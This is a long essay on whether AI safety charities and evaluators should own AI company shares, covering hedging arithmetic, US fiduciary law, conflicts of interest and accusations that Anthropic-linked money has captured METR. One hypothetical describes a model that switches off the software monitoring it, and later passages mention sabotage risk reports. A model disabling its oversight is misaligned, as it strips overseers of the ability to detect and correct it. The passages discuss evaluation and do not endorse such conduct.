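Suppose a safety organization spends $20 million a year: $14 million on staff, $4 million on computing and $2 million on everything else. If AI stock doubles while pay rises by 30% and computing bills rise by 40%, the organization needs an extra $4.2 million a year for staff and $1.6 million for computing, or $5.8 million in total. If it had held $5.8 million in AI stock before the rise, its gain would exactly cover the first year of extra costs.

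If costs stayed at the new level for three years, the organization would need $17.4 million of AI stock, nearly a full year's budget. The hedge also works only if costs and share prices move together. The table shows one-year results, in millions of dollars, for an organization that holds $5.8 million of AI stock.

| AI stock | Pay | Computing bills | Change in costs | Gain or loss on stock | Surplus or shortfall |
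|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | +30% | +40% | +5.8 | +5.8 | 0 |
| Doubles | +30% | −40% | +2.6 | +5.8 | +3.2 |
| Halves | −15% | −20% | −2.9 | −2.9 | 0 |
| Halves | No change | −20% | −0.8 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| Halves | +30% | +40% | +5.8 | −2.9 | −8.7 |

If computing gets cheaper while pay rises, the organization has hedged too much, and $2.6 million of stock would have been enough. The case where stock halves and pay falls by 15% is unlikely because employers rarely cut salaries. Pay would more likely stay the same, leaving the organization $2.1 million short. The worst outcome would follow if investors lost faith in AI shares while developers still had plenty of cash and kept hiring.

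This hedge would also put more than half of an organization's $10 million reserve, enough for six months of spending, into a volatile asset. A fall in AI shares could shrink the organization's grants too, as TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues, so it might lose part of its reserve just as its funder was cutting back. If AI shares rose, the funder could afford to cover the higher costs, so the grantee would have little reason to buy AI stock of its own.

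### Other ways to cover the costs

Long grants move some of the risk to the funder. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Kairos, which helps people start careers in AI safety, received $50 million from Coefficient for two years. Such grants make income predictable, but a fixed sum buys less if pay rises before the money runs out. The funder could promise to top up the grant when pay or computing prices rise by more than an agreed amount, which would deal with the cost directly without requiring the grantee to own shares.

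A long-term computing contract covers rising computing costs more directly than AI stock does, because it fixes the price and reserves the chips. In a shortage, having the chips could matter more than having money. But computing usually gets cheaper, so an organization that signs for three years may end up overpaying for outdated chips. The contract also can't fix the price of tokens from models that haven't been built yet, and an evaluator will need those tokens most.

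Developers can also remove the cost of tokens by giving them away. METR uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to its *Featured Research*. A developer had also donated the stolen credits, and METR says that because it wasn't paying for them, it had no natural limit on spending.

Free tokens protect METR completely against higher token prices for as long as the gifts continue. If a developer stopped giving them, METR would have to pay the market price or run fewer tests. AI stock would give an evaluator a financial interest in the developers' success. However, while a listed company can stop giving free tokens to an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, it can't easily take away that evaluator's gains on its shares.

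## The case for treating AI stock as an ordinary investment

A safety organization might instead own AI stock because it expects a decent return, as most investors do. This is the firewall approach that Roth Tran described. The investment managers ignore the mission, so they neither avoid AI stock nor seek it out.

A smaller endowment pays for less charitable work. Suppose a foundation's $100 million grows by 7% a year for 20 years, reaching $387 million. If avoiding AI stock lowered its return by one percentage point a year, it would have $321 million instead. At a payout of 5%, it would then have about $3.3 million less to give away each year.

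The foundation would change very little by making this sacrifice. When it sells a share on an exchange, another investor buys it, and the company's bank balance stays the same. A charity that sold $10 million of Anthropic stock at the November valuation would be selling less than a thousandth of 1% of the company.

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2026) make the same argument about universities in *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment*. Using a high estimate of fossil fuel holdings, the two law professors calculate that American universities would sell about $33 billion if they all divested. Investors trade more than $500 billion of US stocks on an average day. Even if the sales pushed prices down, other investors would soon buy the cheap shares.

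They also point to the cost of a portfolio with exclusions. Fidelity's "sustainability" index fund charges 0.11% a year, against 0.015% for its fund of the whole US market. On $100 million, the difference is $95,000 a year. The sustainability fund holds 268 companies, compared with 3,818 in the whole-market fund, and a third of its value is in Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. A safety organization that bought this fund for ethical reasons could easily end up with more AI stock than before.

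The fees alone are a weak reason to keep AI stock. In the example above, they would leave the foundation less than 2% poorer after 20 years. The loss of a percentage point a year is only an assumption, and if the market prices AI stock fairly, a fund without it should earn about as much on average for the risk it takes. Such a fund would be less diversified and would have missed the large gains of recent years, but those gains don't show that AI stock will keep beating the market. The firewall approach therefore depends less on the cost of selling than on the claim that selling achieves little.

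Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, like Hillebrandt, allow an exception for private investments. If a gas field can't go ahead without a university's money, the university can stop or shrink the project by refusing to invest. They think such cases are becoming rarer as private markets grow. But the exception matters for AI, because several safety funders bought their shares directly from a young company.

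### Tallinn's policy

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, defended his investments in an online discussion about the company's early backers. He described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He added that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had in practice followed similar policies.

People often ask Tallinn why he invests in something he fears. He thinks they usually make the mistake of assuming that AI would advance much more slowly without his money. But he called the criticism fair if one asks what policy everyone in his position should follow, instead of looking at his purchases alone.

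He said he was open to improving the policy, as long as any new version accounted for certain facts. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and he believes venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he hadn't. He also gives away more when he is richer, and his donations are needed more when AI progresses faster.

Tallinn's policy mixes the firewall approach with mission hedging. The points about founders and about his wealth fit the firewall approach, and the claim that his giving is more needed when AI moves fast is the argument for mission hedging.

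Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, doubted that one person's choice is much evidence of what similar people will choose, so he didn't base his decision on that reasoning. He had declined mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or help with something he thought increased the danger. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favor. Tallinn replied that he had also hesitated over the signal, but that a world in which he had declined didn't seem obviously better to him.

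Another critic argued that Anthropic would have struggled to get started without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and that people worried about AI should have agreed not to help. Tallinn answered that the founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better price. He thought they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. He conceded that investors known to care about safety might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure.

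That concession weakens Tallinn's case. A venture capital firm could have supplied the same money, but its investment wouldn't have reassured safety researchers who were deciding whether to join Anthropic, as his may have.

The critic also asked whether the safety work Tallinn pays for has made up for any harm his investments did, and Tallinn agreed that this was uncertain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes part of his giving, made $16 million of grants in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, and he said that about half of his philanthropy doesn't appear in its list. It's less clear how much of this money came from AI stock. He mentioned cryptocurrency prices and the difficulty of selling private shares as limits on his giving. If powerful AI arrives very soon, he wrote, his policy "does not work too well", because he won't be able to sell in time. Anthropic's listing should make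 selling easier once the lock-up ends, if he still owns his shares.

Tallinn once had a more ambitious reason to invest. In a 2023 interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said he had wanted to "displace money that doesn’t care" and so steer AI companies toward safety, but by then he thought this plan had failed. The argument about proceeds doesn't depend on the plan's success, since an investor with no influence over a company can still give away the profits.

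### What US law requires

Tallinn can invest his own money however he likes, but a charity's board has legal duties. Most of the rules on investment come from the *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2006), which NCCUSL, a national body of lawyers, drafted for states to adopt. Nearly every state has adopted it.

The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2009), a typical version of the law, requires the people who manage a charity's money to act in good faith and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. They must keep costs reasonable and judge each asset as part of the whole portfolio, so whether a risky AI share is acceptable may depend on the size of the holding. They must also diversify, unless special circumstances make an undiversified portfolio better for the fund's purposes. Trust law contains nearly the same duty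 and exception, as in the Utah Code's *Diversification* (2025).

Boards also owe a duty of loyalty, which Schanzenbach and Sitkoff explain in a longer paper, *Divesting University Endowments* (2026). If a charity is a nonprofit corporation, as most universities are, its board must manage unrestricted money in the organization's best interests. A board that sold a few shares because it found the company distasteful might get away with it if the cost was trivial. Trust law, which is stricter, usually applies to a gift that the donor restricted to a particular use. The board must then act solely for that use, and acting from any other motive is a breach, even if the decision costs nothing.

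In their view, a board may let nonfinancial concerns affect its investments only if doing so fits the charity's purpose and the effect on the portfolio is reasonable given that purpose. They suggest asking whether the charity could have spent money directly on the same aim. The same test applies to avoiding an asset as to favoring one, because holding more of one asset means holding less of another.

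Universities will rarely pass this test. Their purpose is research and education, and Harvard's endowment alone contains more than 14,000 restricted funds, many with narrower purposes such as cancer research or scholarships in classics. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff also argue that a university should be a forum for debate and shouldn't take sides through its investments.

Neither point applies well to a safety organization, which has one main cause and has already taken a side. Their example of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, is a closer comparison. They predict that a court would let it sell its fossil fuel shares even though the sale wouldn't affect the companies and would make its portfolio less diversified. Refusing to own the shares would express what the group stands for, which can legally count as a benefit. But an environmental charity would struggle to defend a policy that added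 1% a year in costs and left it with only ten holdings.

By the same reasoning, a safety organization could probably exclude AI stock if it kept the cost down, and it might occasionally have to. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff suggest that Greenpeace could arguably breach its duty of loyalty by investing directly in a whale-blubber factory. A group whose stated purpose is to stop the training of frontier models might be in a similar position if it joined a developer's funding round. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff know of no court decision on either of their examples, so these are informed predictions.

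A board that invests only for risk and return avoids most of this uncertainty. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff call that policy "all but a fiduciary safe harbor". State attorneys general, the traditional enforcers, have rarely sued over endowments, but most states now also let the donor of a restricted gift sue. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend the firewall approach even to a charity that could lawfully take another.

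Extra AI stock held as a mission hedge would be harder to defend. The uniform act requires boards to consider an asset's "special relationship or special value" to the charity's purposes. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charities* concludes that this provision, combined with the exception for special circumstances, seems to permit a portfolio made up entirely of mission-related investments, even if it would look imprudent on financial grounds alone. On that reading, a safety funder might be able to hold a great deal of AI stock. But the stock serves the mission only if it pays out when money is most useful, and a board would have to show why it expected that. The board should also record its reasons, since courts can resolve doubts against a trustee who kept poor records.

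### When the shares are a gift

The law gives a charity more freedom in deciding whether to accept AI stock than in deciding whether to keep it. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff treat accepting or refusing a gift as a decision about how to run the charity, so the investment rules don't yet apply. Courts normally leave that decision alone if the board followed a rational process. An evaluator could turn down a gift of Anthropic shares to protect its independence without having to prove that the refusal made financial sense.

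Once a charity accepts donated shares, it must follow the investment rules. Under the uniform act, it has a "reasonable time" to decide whether to keep or sell the shares and to carry out the decision. The act has no lasting exemption for gifts, so a charity can't leave most of its money in one company just because a donor gave it that company's stock.

A donor can use the gift's written terms to override the duties to diversify and to review new property. An Anthropic employee, for example, could give shares on the condition that the charity hold them for ten years. If resale restrictions prevent a board from selling shares, a court would be unlikely to blame it for keeping them, but the board would be wise to plan for when the restrictions end.

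### What other foundations do

Most large American foundations seem to have followed the firewall approach, at least until a decade ago. The Center for Effective Philanthropy surveyed foundations that gave away at least $10 million a year. Its president, Phil Buchanan, reported in *Is Maximizing Returns the Right Approach for Foundation Endowments?* (2015) that more than 80% of the 60 that answered excluded nothing from their investments. Most of the others avoided tobacco, and only three had divested from fossil fuels.

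There doesn't seem to be a newer survey on the same question. Evans (2025), in *Foundations own huge amounts of stocks. Are they using them for good?*, reported a gradual move toward investing in line with a foundation's values. The Ford Foundation, for instance, committed $1 billion over ten years, about 8% of its endowment at the time, to investments meant to earn a financial and a social return. A foundation can make such investments without excluding anything from the rest of its portfolio. Evans also noted that in 2022 an English court gave charities more freedom to exclude companies that don't act consistently with the Paris climate agreement, even at some financial risk.

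The survey shows that the firewall approach was normal, which is only weak evidence that it was right. Buchanan had met foundation leaders who argued passionately in private that screening was irresponsible and pointless, but few seemed willing to say so publicly. Roy Swan, Ford's director of mission investments, told Evans that inertia and skeptical boards hold many foundations back. Some foundations may never have given the question much thought.

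### How much AI stock an ordinary investor would hold

The firewall approach gives a charity no reason to own more AI stock than other investors do. A charity with an index fund would keep it, including the AI companies. To hold more, its managers would have to be confident enough that the market undervalues AI stock to accept the extra risk.

Treating AI stock as an ordinary investment usually gives a charity with a large stake a reason to sell, since firm-specific risk earns no extra return on average. If a charity has 80% of a $10 million reserve in one company and the shares fall by half, it loses $4 million. With only 5% of the reserve in that company, it would lose $250,000.

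Anthropic employees become free to give away more of their shares in 2027, and many charities may then have to decide how much of the donated stock to keep. A board that treats AI stock as an ordinary investment would sell most of it as soon as it could and put the money in a diversified fund, while one that wanted a mission hedge might keep much more.

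## The case for holding no AI stock

Selling most of a large stake deals with the financial risk of owning it, but some critics think a safety organization shouldn't keep even a small one. Their main argument is about conflicts of interest. It has four premises:

1. The stake gains or loses value depending on what the organization finds or recommends.
2. People often don't notice when their own interests affect their judgment.
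3. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened.
4. A safety organization has influence only if people believe it.

If all four are true, AI stock can cost a safety organization influence even when its staff are honest and careful.

Some organizations' findings are much more likely to affect share prices than others'. An evaluator that reports a dangerous ability in a new model might delay a product that investors are counting on. A group that studies the mathematics of small neural networks will rarely publish anything that moves a share price. A grantmaker could affect share prices through its funding decisions rather than test results, for example by choosing whether to fund a campaign for strict limits on training.

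AI stock in an organization's endowment could bias its evaluators' judgment even if they are honest. Evaluators constantly make choices with no clear right answer, such as how many more tests to run or whether to call a risk "moderate" or "serious". They might look harder for an innocent explanation when a result could reduce the value of the endowment. Most of the research on how much financial interests affect judgment comes from medicine.

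Outsiders can't easily check whether owning AI stock has influenced an evaluator's work, because a published report doesn't show which tests the evaluator decided not to run, and much of the evidence about a new model is confidential. A nonprofit also can't order a developer to do anything, so it has to persuade developers, governments or the public. METR told Transformer that it had declined donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality".

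It matters both that an evaluator is impartial and that outsiders can see that it is. Even if its staff were immune to bias, outsiders couldn't know this and would have reason to discount its reassurances. If the evaluator kept its shares secret, people would trust its reports, but any bias would remain.

### A fault before a share sale

Suppose an evaluator has a $10 million reserve, including $4 million in shares of one developer. The developer's employees donated the shares, and the evaluator can't sell them for another six weeks. The developer plans to release a model next month and sell new shares soon afterwards. While testing the model, the evaluator finds that the model sometimes switches off the software monitoring it. The developer's engineers blame the test setup. They may be right, but the evaluator would need three weeks to find out.

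If the evaluator publishes a warning and the shares fall by 10%, it loses $400,000, or about a year's base salary for a senior METR researcher. Checking the result first, softening the wording or telling only the developer would each protect the shares for a while. There are also good scientific reasons for each choice, so nobody could show from the final report that money had made a difference.

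Even after the six weeks, the evaluator couldn't safely sell its shares before publishing. If it learned of the fault through confidential access, selling before the public knew would probably be insider trading. An evaluator with no shares would avoid this problem, though it might still worry that the developer would cut off its access to new models.

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (Scholl, 2024) argues that AI companies give their staff a dangerous incentive. They pay almost everyone partly in shares, including the people who judge whether a model is safe to release, so anyone who warns of a danger may lose a great deal of money. One objection raised in response was that holding the shares would make a warning more convincing.

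One commenter said the best objection he knew to paying evaluators in cash was that holding stock makes an alarm a *costly signal*, which people believe because the evaluator loses money by sending it. Colleagues might also trust evaluators more if the company paid them like everyone else. Another commenter answered that a company should act on its evaluators' estimate of the risk, whatever it costs them personally, and that if the cost matters, the company's process for managing risk is already broken. The first commenter agreed, but didn't expect companies to have a good process. He still favored paying evaluators in cash.

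A costly signal also helps only when the evaluator issues a warning. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious fault. An evaluator without shares catches 18 of them and wrongly warns about 8 of the 80 sound models. An evaluator with shares requires more evidence before it warns, so it catches only 12 and wrongly warns about 2.

| | No shares | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 26 | 14 |
| Correct warnings | 18 (69%) | 12 (86%) |
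| All-clears | 74 | 86 |
| Wrong all-clears | 2 (3%) | 8 (9%) |

These numbers are invented, but a higher bar for warnings will usually have this effect. The shareholder's warnings deserve more trust and its all-clears less. The shareholder also raises fewer false alarms, which is a benefit, but it lets four times as many faulty models through.

People can also send a costly signal by giving up shares. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, warning that AI could kill everyone. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so a general slowdown in AI would probably cost him money.

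A charity could send a similar signal by publicly turning down a gift of shares. This would cost it money once, and it would have no stake that could affect its next report.

### Endorsement, complicity and insurance

Owning shares can look like approval of the company, which was one reason Wei Dai gave for not investing in Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, had a similar worry when he left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for Anthropic. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that safety-minded people who join AI companies may lead the public to trust those companies too much, and he tried to prevent this by explaining at length where he disagreed with Anthropic.

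A charity could publish a similar statement about its shares, but many people would hear about the shares and never read the statement. Owning shares would also make it more awkward for the charity to criticize the company, which could ask why the charity was happy to profit from conduct it condemned. This objection is much stronger for a stake bought in a funding round than for an index fund, which few people take as a sign of approval.

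Other critics think profiting from something harmful is wrong regardless of the consequences. They compare a safety donor who owns AI stock to an animal welfare donor who invests in factory farms. Their objection applies even if another investor would otherwise buy the shares or the donor will spend the profits well.

The complicity argument depends on whether the company is doing something wrong, and people who worry about AI disagree about that. Carlsmith thinks companies like Anthropic are building a technology with at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, given that others would build the technology anyway. Someone with his views could own Anthropic shares without feeling complicit, but those who think no company should be building this technology may not be able to. They would also have to explain why it's acceptable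 to take a donation funded by selling those shares.

Another worry is *moral hazard*, the tendency of insured people to take less care. A charity with a mission hedge may try less hard to prevent the problem it has insured itself against, as Roth Tran feared anti-tobacco staff might.

Suppose a group has a $20 million endowment, half of it in AI stock, and campaigns for a law to limit the training of frontier models. If the law passes, AI stock falls by 40% and the group loses $4 million. If the law fails, AI stock rises by 60% and the group gains $6 million. The group is therefore $10 million richer if its campaign fails than if it succeeds.

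The comparison with insurance is imperfect because a charity, unlike a homeowner, has to spend its gains on its mission. Its staff would also suffer in a catastrophe, and no payout would compensate them for that. But a bigger budget brings them more colleagues and better pay. A more realistic danger than laziness is that they'd gradually come to prefer projects that are useful if AI keeps advancing, such as testing models, to projects that might slow it down.

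### What refusing the money costs

A charity can avoid holding AI stock without turning down gifts of it. If it sells a $10 million gift at once, it keeps the $10 million and gives up only the later gains, though these could be large. If it put the money in an index fund that rose by 20% while AI stock tripled, it would have $12 million to spend on safety instead of $30 million. If AI stock halved, selling would have saved it money.

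Refusing the gift would cost the charity the full $10 million. If a lock-up prevents a quick sale, the charity could ask the donor to wait, or to give the shares to a donor-advised fund that will sell them and pass on the cash. The charity would still have an interest in the share price until the sale, but it would not own the shares.

### The debate over Carlsmith's equity

Carlsmith's new job was to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He acknowledged in his post that owning Anthropic equity might make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He thought the public shares he already owned, whose prices tend to move with the AI industry, raised the same worry less directly. An employee with influence over safety decisions can affect the value of their own company's shares much more than that of other companies' shares.

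Scholl asked him why he was comfortable taking the equity. In Scholl's view, anyone who evaluates such a system should first make sure they won't lose huge sums if they conclude it's unsafe. Scholl had asked a similar question in the comments on Holden Karnofsky's *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), when Karnofsky was moving to a think tank to work on AI policy. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development. Karnofsky replied that his wife, Anthropic's president, didn't plan to sell all of her equity, in part because it carried important voting rights.

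Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He added that, besides biasing people's beliefs, equity can lead someone who sees a danger clearly to prefer what is good for shareholders to what is good for the world. But he didn't want to turn down so much money casually. He could donate some of it, and he also cared about his family's security and his freedom to choose later work. He decided to accept the equity for now and keep thinking about it.

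He also thought that many effective altruists should be glad, on balance, that Anthropic employees hadn't refused their equity, though this would depend on how much the employees gave away and to whom. He saw a problem with expecting only safety staff to give up their shares. If the company didn't replace the shares with cash, safety jobs would pay much less than jobs making models more capable, and fewer good researchers would want them.

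Drake Thomas, who works on training models at Anthropic, defended keeping the equity on different grounds. He had made a binding pledge to give half of his to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. He conceded that this gave him an altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed, but said that because his colleagues would give far more to similar causes, he would have "99% as much of an altruistic incentive" for the company to do well even without shares of his own. He thought most people reading his comment were in a similar position.

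Thomas also said he had never noticed his equity affecting his arguments inside the company. Another commenter pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Thomas accepted that outsiders could reasonably doubt him, and said he had no argument likely to convince them. But he was confident that his social circle biased him far more than his shares did. He guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affects someone's views on these questions at least ten times as much as owning shares does.

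He may be right about the size of these effects, but it's easier to give up shares than to change one's friends. An unavoidable large bias is also a poor reason to add a smaller, avoidable one. Thomas himself agreed that Carlsmith had a stronger reason than he did to refuse equity, because it might matter more for the public to see that Carlsmith was independent.

### Charities that own no shares but live on donations

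Thomas's argument applies even better to a charity than to him, because a charity has no private fortune to protect and values money mainly for the work it funds. Suppose a research group spends $10 million a year, gets $6 million of it from Anthropic employees, and owns $500,000 of Anthropic stock. If the share price halves and donations fall in proportion, the group loses $3 million a year in donations and $250,000 on its shares. Selling the shares beforehand would prevent only about 8% of the first year's loss.

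If the conflict-of-interest argument is right about shares, it's more natural to conclude that the donations are also a problem than that the group might as well keep its shares. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 essay on the EA Forum, compares groups that depend on Anthropic wealth to a research institute that evaluates a drug company's products with the company's money. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest, the institute gradually becomes less able to report that a drug doesn't work.

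The comparison is a little unfair to the donors, who are individuals with varied opinions rather than a company with one budget. Some of them may want to fund criticism of their employer. Still, depending on donations can be worse than owning shares in one respect. If a charity publishes a harsh report about Anthropic, its donors can give their money to someone else the next year. The charity would keep any shares it owns, and one report probably won't move the price of a $1.5 trillion company much.

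A charity that wants to avoid this conflict therefore needs a policy on donations as well as investments. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Smaller groups may struggle to afford such a policy, especially if it also covers funders who own AI stock, because so much of the field's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna.

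## The charge that AI money has captured safety organizations

Some critics think a policy on donations comes too late, because money from AI companies' shares already shapes what the whole field studies and says. They call this *capture*, a word that usually describes government agencies that have come to serve the industries they regulate.

In October 2025 White House AI czar David Sacks accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, Anthropic frightens officials into making rules that suit the company. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that Clark and his colleagues weren't faking their worries. He also cited the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincere but says the company still benefits from presenting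 safety as a problem.

Sacks was attacking a company, but similar charges against nonprofits drew wide attention in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and suggested METR for the job. Two days later Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, published a long post on X that had nearly 5 million views by the next day.

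Bass (2026) claimed that METR depends on the growth of more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock. He said Moskovitz put the stock into Good Ventures, which funds most of the groups around METR. He argued that METR can't risk reporting anything that would seriously hurt Anthropic, because many of METR's funders would fail if the company did. "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," he wrote, and he called for Congress to investigate.

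Bass also described a feedback loop involving the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has the same funders and whose articles appear in outlets such as *Time* and *The Verge*. In Bass's account, when Anthropic's shares rise, there is more money for alarming articles, which increase the demand for evaluators and make Anthropic's models look powerful. This loop could work even if everyone in it were sincere.

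The New York Post focused on personal connections. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article that relayed the Post's claims, noted that METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Paul Christiano, who led ARC, had been Amodei's housemate and his colleague at OpenAI. The Post also pointed out that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had ties to effective altruism as a student, and that several staff came from the University of Oxford. Coming from Oxford is very weak evidence of bias, but most auditors would have to disclose something like the housemate connection.

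Critics within effective altruism have described a similar loop that nobody designed. The movement persuaded people that AI was dangerous, and some of them went to work at AI companies and became rich. They now give to the causes the movement recommends, including groups that scrutinize those companies. An Anthropic employee is more likely to see the value of a better safety test than of a campaign to shut Anthropic down. Groups whose work fits Anthropic's plans may therefore grow faster, without anyone telling researchers what to write.

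On this account, a group is captured once its funding has made it less able to publish findings that would badly hurt its donors, even if it never has any. That is hard to observe, but the argument includes predictions for about 2031. Money from Anthropic shares would supply more than 40% of AI safety funding, and groups that had called for binding limits on AI would have grown more slowly than average. METR would have grown more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it got substantial funding from governments or other sources outside the industry. The argument would be wrong if most of the field's money came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic.

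### Following the money from Anthropic to METR

Bass traces a chain from Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving to METR. The stake is real, but Bass values it at more than $7.7 billion by assuming the largest holding that Forbes thought possible.

Moskovitz's own statement supports Bass's claim that Good Ventures holds the shares, but the foundation's tax filing doesn't confirm it. Bass also claimed that the stake makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. That could be true, but the filing doesn't show it. If the $10.1 billion of assets in the filing doesn't include the stake, adding $7.7 billion gives $17.8 billion, of which Anthropic would be 43%. The proportion would be higher if the filing already includes part of the stake, or if the other investments have since lost value.

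Nobody seriously disputes that Good Ventures funds most of Coefficient's giving, though Protos notes that they are legally separate. Bass's inference that the funders would go bankrupt without Anthropic is much more doubtful. At Coefficient's expected 2026 giving of about $2 billion, assets of $10.1 billion would last about five years even if they earned nothing and no one else contributed. Anthropic's failure might force deep cuts, especially if other technology shares fell with it, but it probably wouldn't bankrupt Coefficient.

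Bass's case is weakest on funding for METR, whose public list of supporters includes neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures. The list includes the Audacious Project (a funding program at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Coefficient made a grant in 2022 to ARC, which was METR's parent until METR became a separate nonprofit at the end of 2023. METR says the grant never paid for its operations.

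Coefficient's money has at least one indirect route to METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, reported that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that Coefficient had funded the program. Gyges suspects that Coefficient and RAND both understood where the money would end up, but concedes that this is impossible to prove. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026, it is about 14% of the total. METR also receives money from pooled funds, which combine many people's gifts, so a list of its supporters can't show where all its money originally came from.

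The chain fits some other organizations much better. Coefficient gave Redwood Research its $36 million grant directly. It has also given Tarbell $3.7 million in two awards, according to Protos, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says it doesn't let donors control its reporting. Bass has shown a financial link to Tarbell, but he can only infer that it changes what journalists write.

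### METR's answer, and the ties that money doesn't explain

METR answers the charge mainly by restricting whose money it takes. It accepts no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. The second rule excludes the largest pool of new money in the field, the pledged Anthropic shares.

The rule evidently doesn't cover investors. Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, has a Survival and Flourishing Fund that has earmarked up to $752,000 for METR. This link is more direct than the one Bass described, but the sum is small, about 1% of what METR raised in six months.

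METR's fundraising success also bears on the prediction that it would fall behind evaluators closer to Anthropic. According to METR's *Updates*, the new commitments will pay for work including risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. So far METR doesn't seem short of money, but much of its support comes from outside the industry, an exception the prediction allowed for.

Gyges argues that METR's refusal of cash means little because it accepts free tokens, the main product AI developers sell. However, Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that supply tokens. The free tokens give METR a reason to stay on good terms with all of these developers, but not an obvious reason to favor Anthropic.

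The personal ties are better documented than the financial ones. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges says the rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. Several prominent METR employees previously held prominent roles at Coefficient.

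In October 2025 METR reviewed Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which argued that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, one of the report's four authors, had helped to run Coefficient when it funded METR's parent, and he is married to Anthropic's president. METR would still have this problem of overlapping relationships if it refused all money connected with AI.

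### Exaggerating danger and going easy on Anthropic

Critics make two charges that partly conflict. One is that AI money leads safety groups to exaggerate danger, as Sacks said of Anthropic and Bass of the wider network. The other is that it leads METR to go easy on Anthropic. An evaluator could do both by warning about AI in general while vouching for one company, but the two charges imply different results when METR reviews Anthropic's own claims.

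| Situation | If METR exaggerates danger | If METR goes easy on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic says a risk is low | METR disputes it | METR accepts it |
| Anthropic's evidence is weak | METR treats the gap as a sign of danger | METR overlooks the gap |
| A measurement is uncertain | METR stresses the alarming end | METR stresses the reassuring end |
| A rival has similar faults | METR is harsh on both | METR is harsher on the rival |

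Some findings can't help distinguish between the charges. For example, a report that Anthropic's models are improving very quickly may both frighten the public and please shareholders. Findings about the company's safeguards or the quality of its evidence are a better test, because investors have little reason to welcome criticism of either.

The timing also counts against the charge of exaggeration. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn were paying for work on AI risk years before Anthropic was founded in 2021, so their fears can't have started with its shares. The shares may still have helped people with those fears get much more attention. That is a more plausible version of Bass's loop, but it has no bearing on whether the fears are justified.

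### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) assessed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. The review was fairly mild. It found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly, and it asked for more analysis in places.

Two months later, METR (2026) was much more critical. It concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. A survey of how staff used the model was too small and poorly framed, and its questions weren't detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only this evidence.

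But METR did agree with Anthropic's conclusion, because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the work in key fields and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of them since its release. An evaluator that wanted to exaggerate danger could have stopped after criticizing the weak evidence, and one that wanted to protect Anthropic would have had little reason to publicize a counting mistake. A critic could answer that METR supplied the argument Anthropic had failed to make, and that the reassuring conclusion mattered most to the company. That is possible, but METR's conclusion may simply have been correct.

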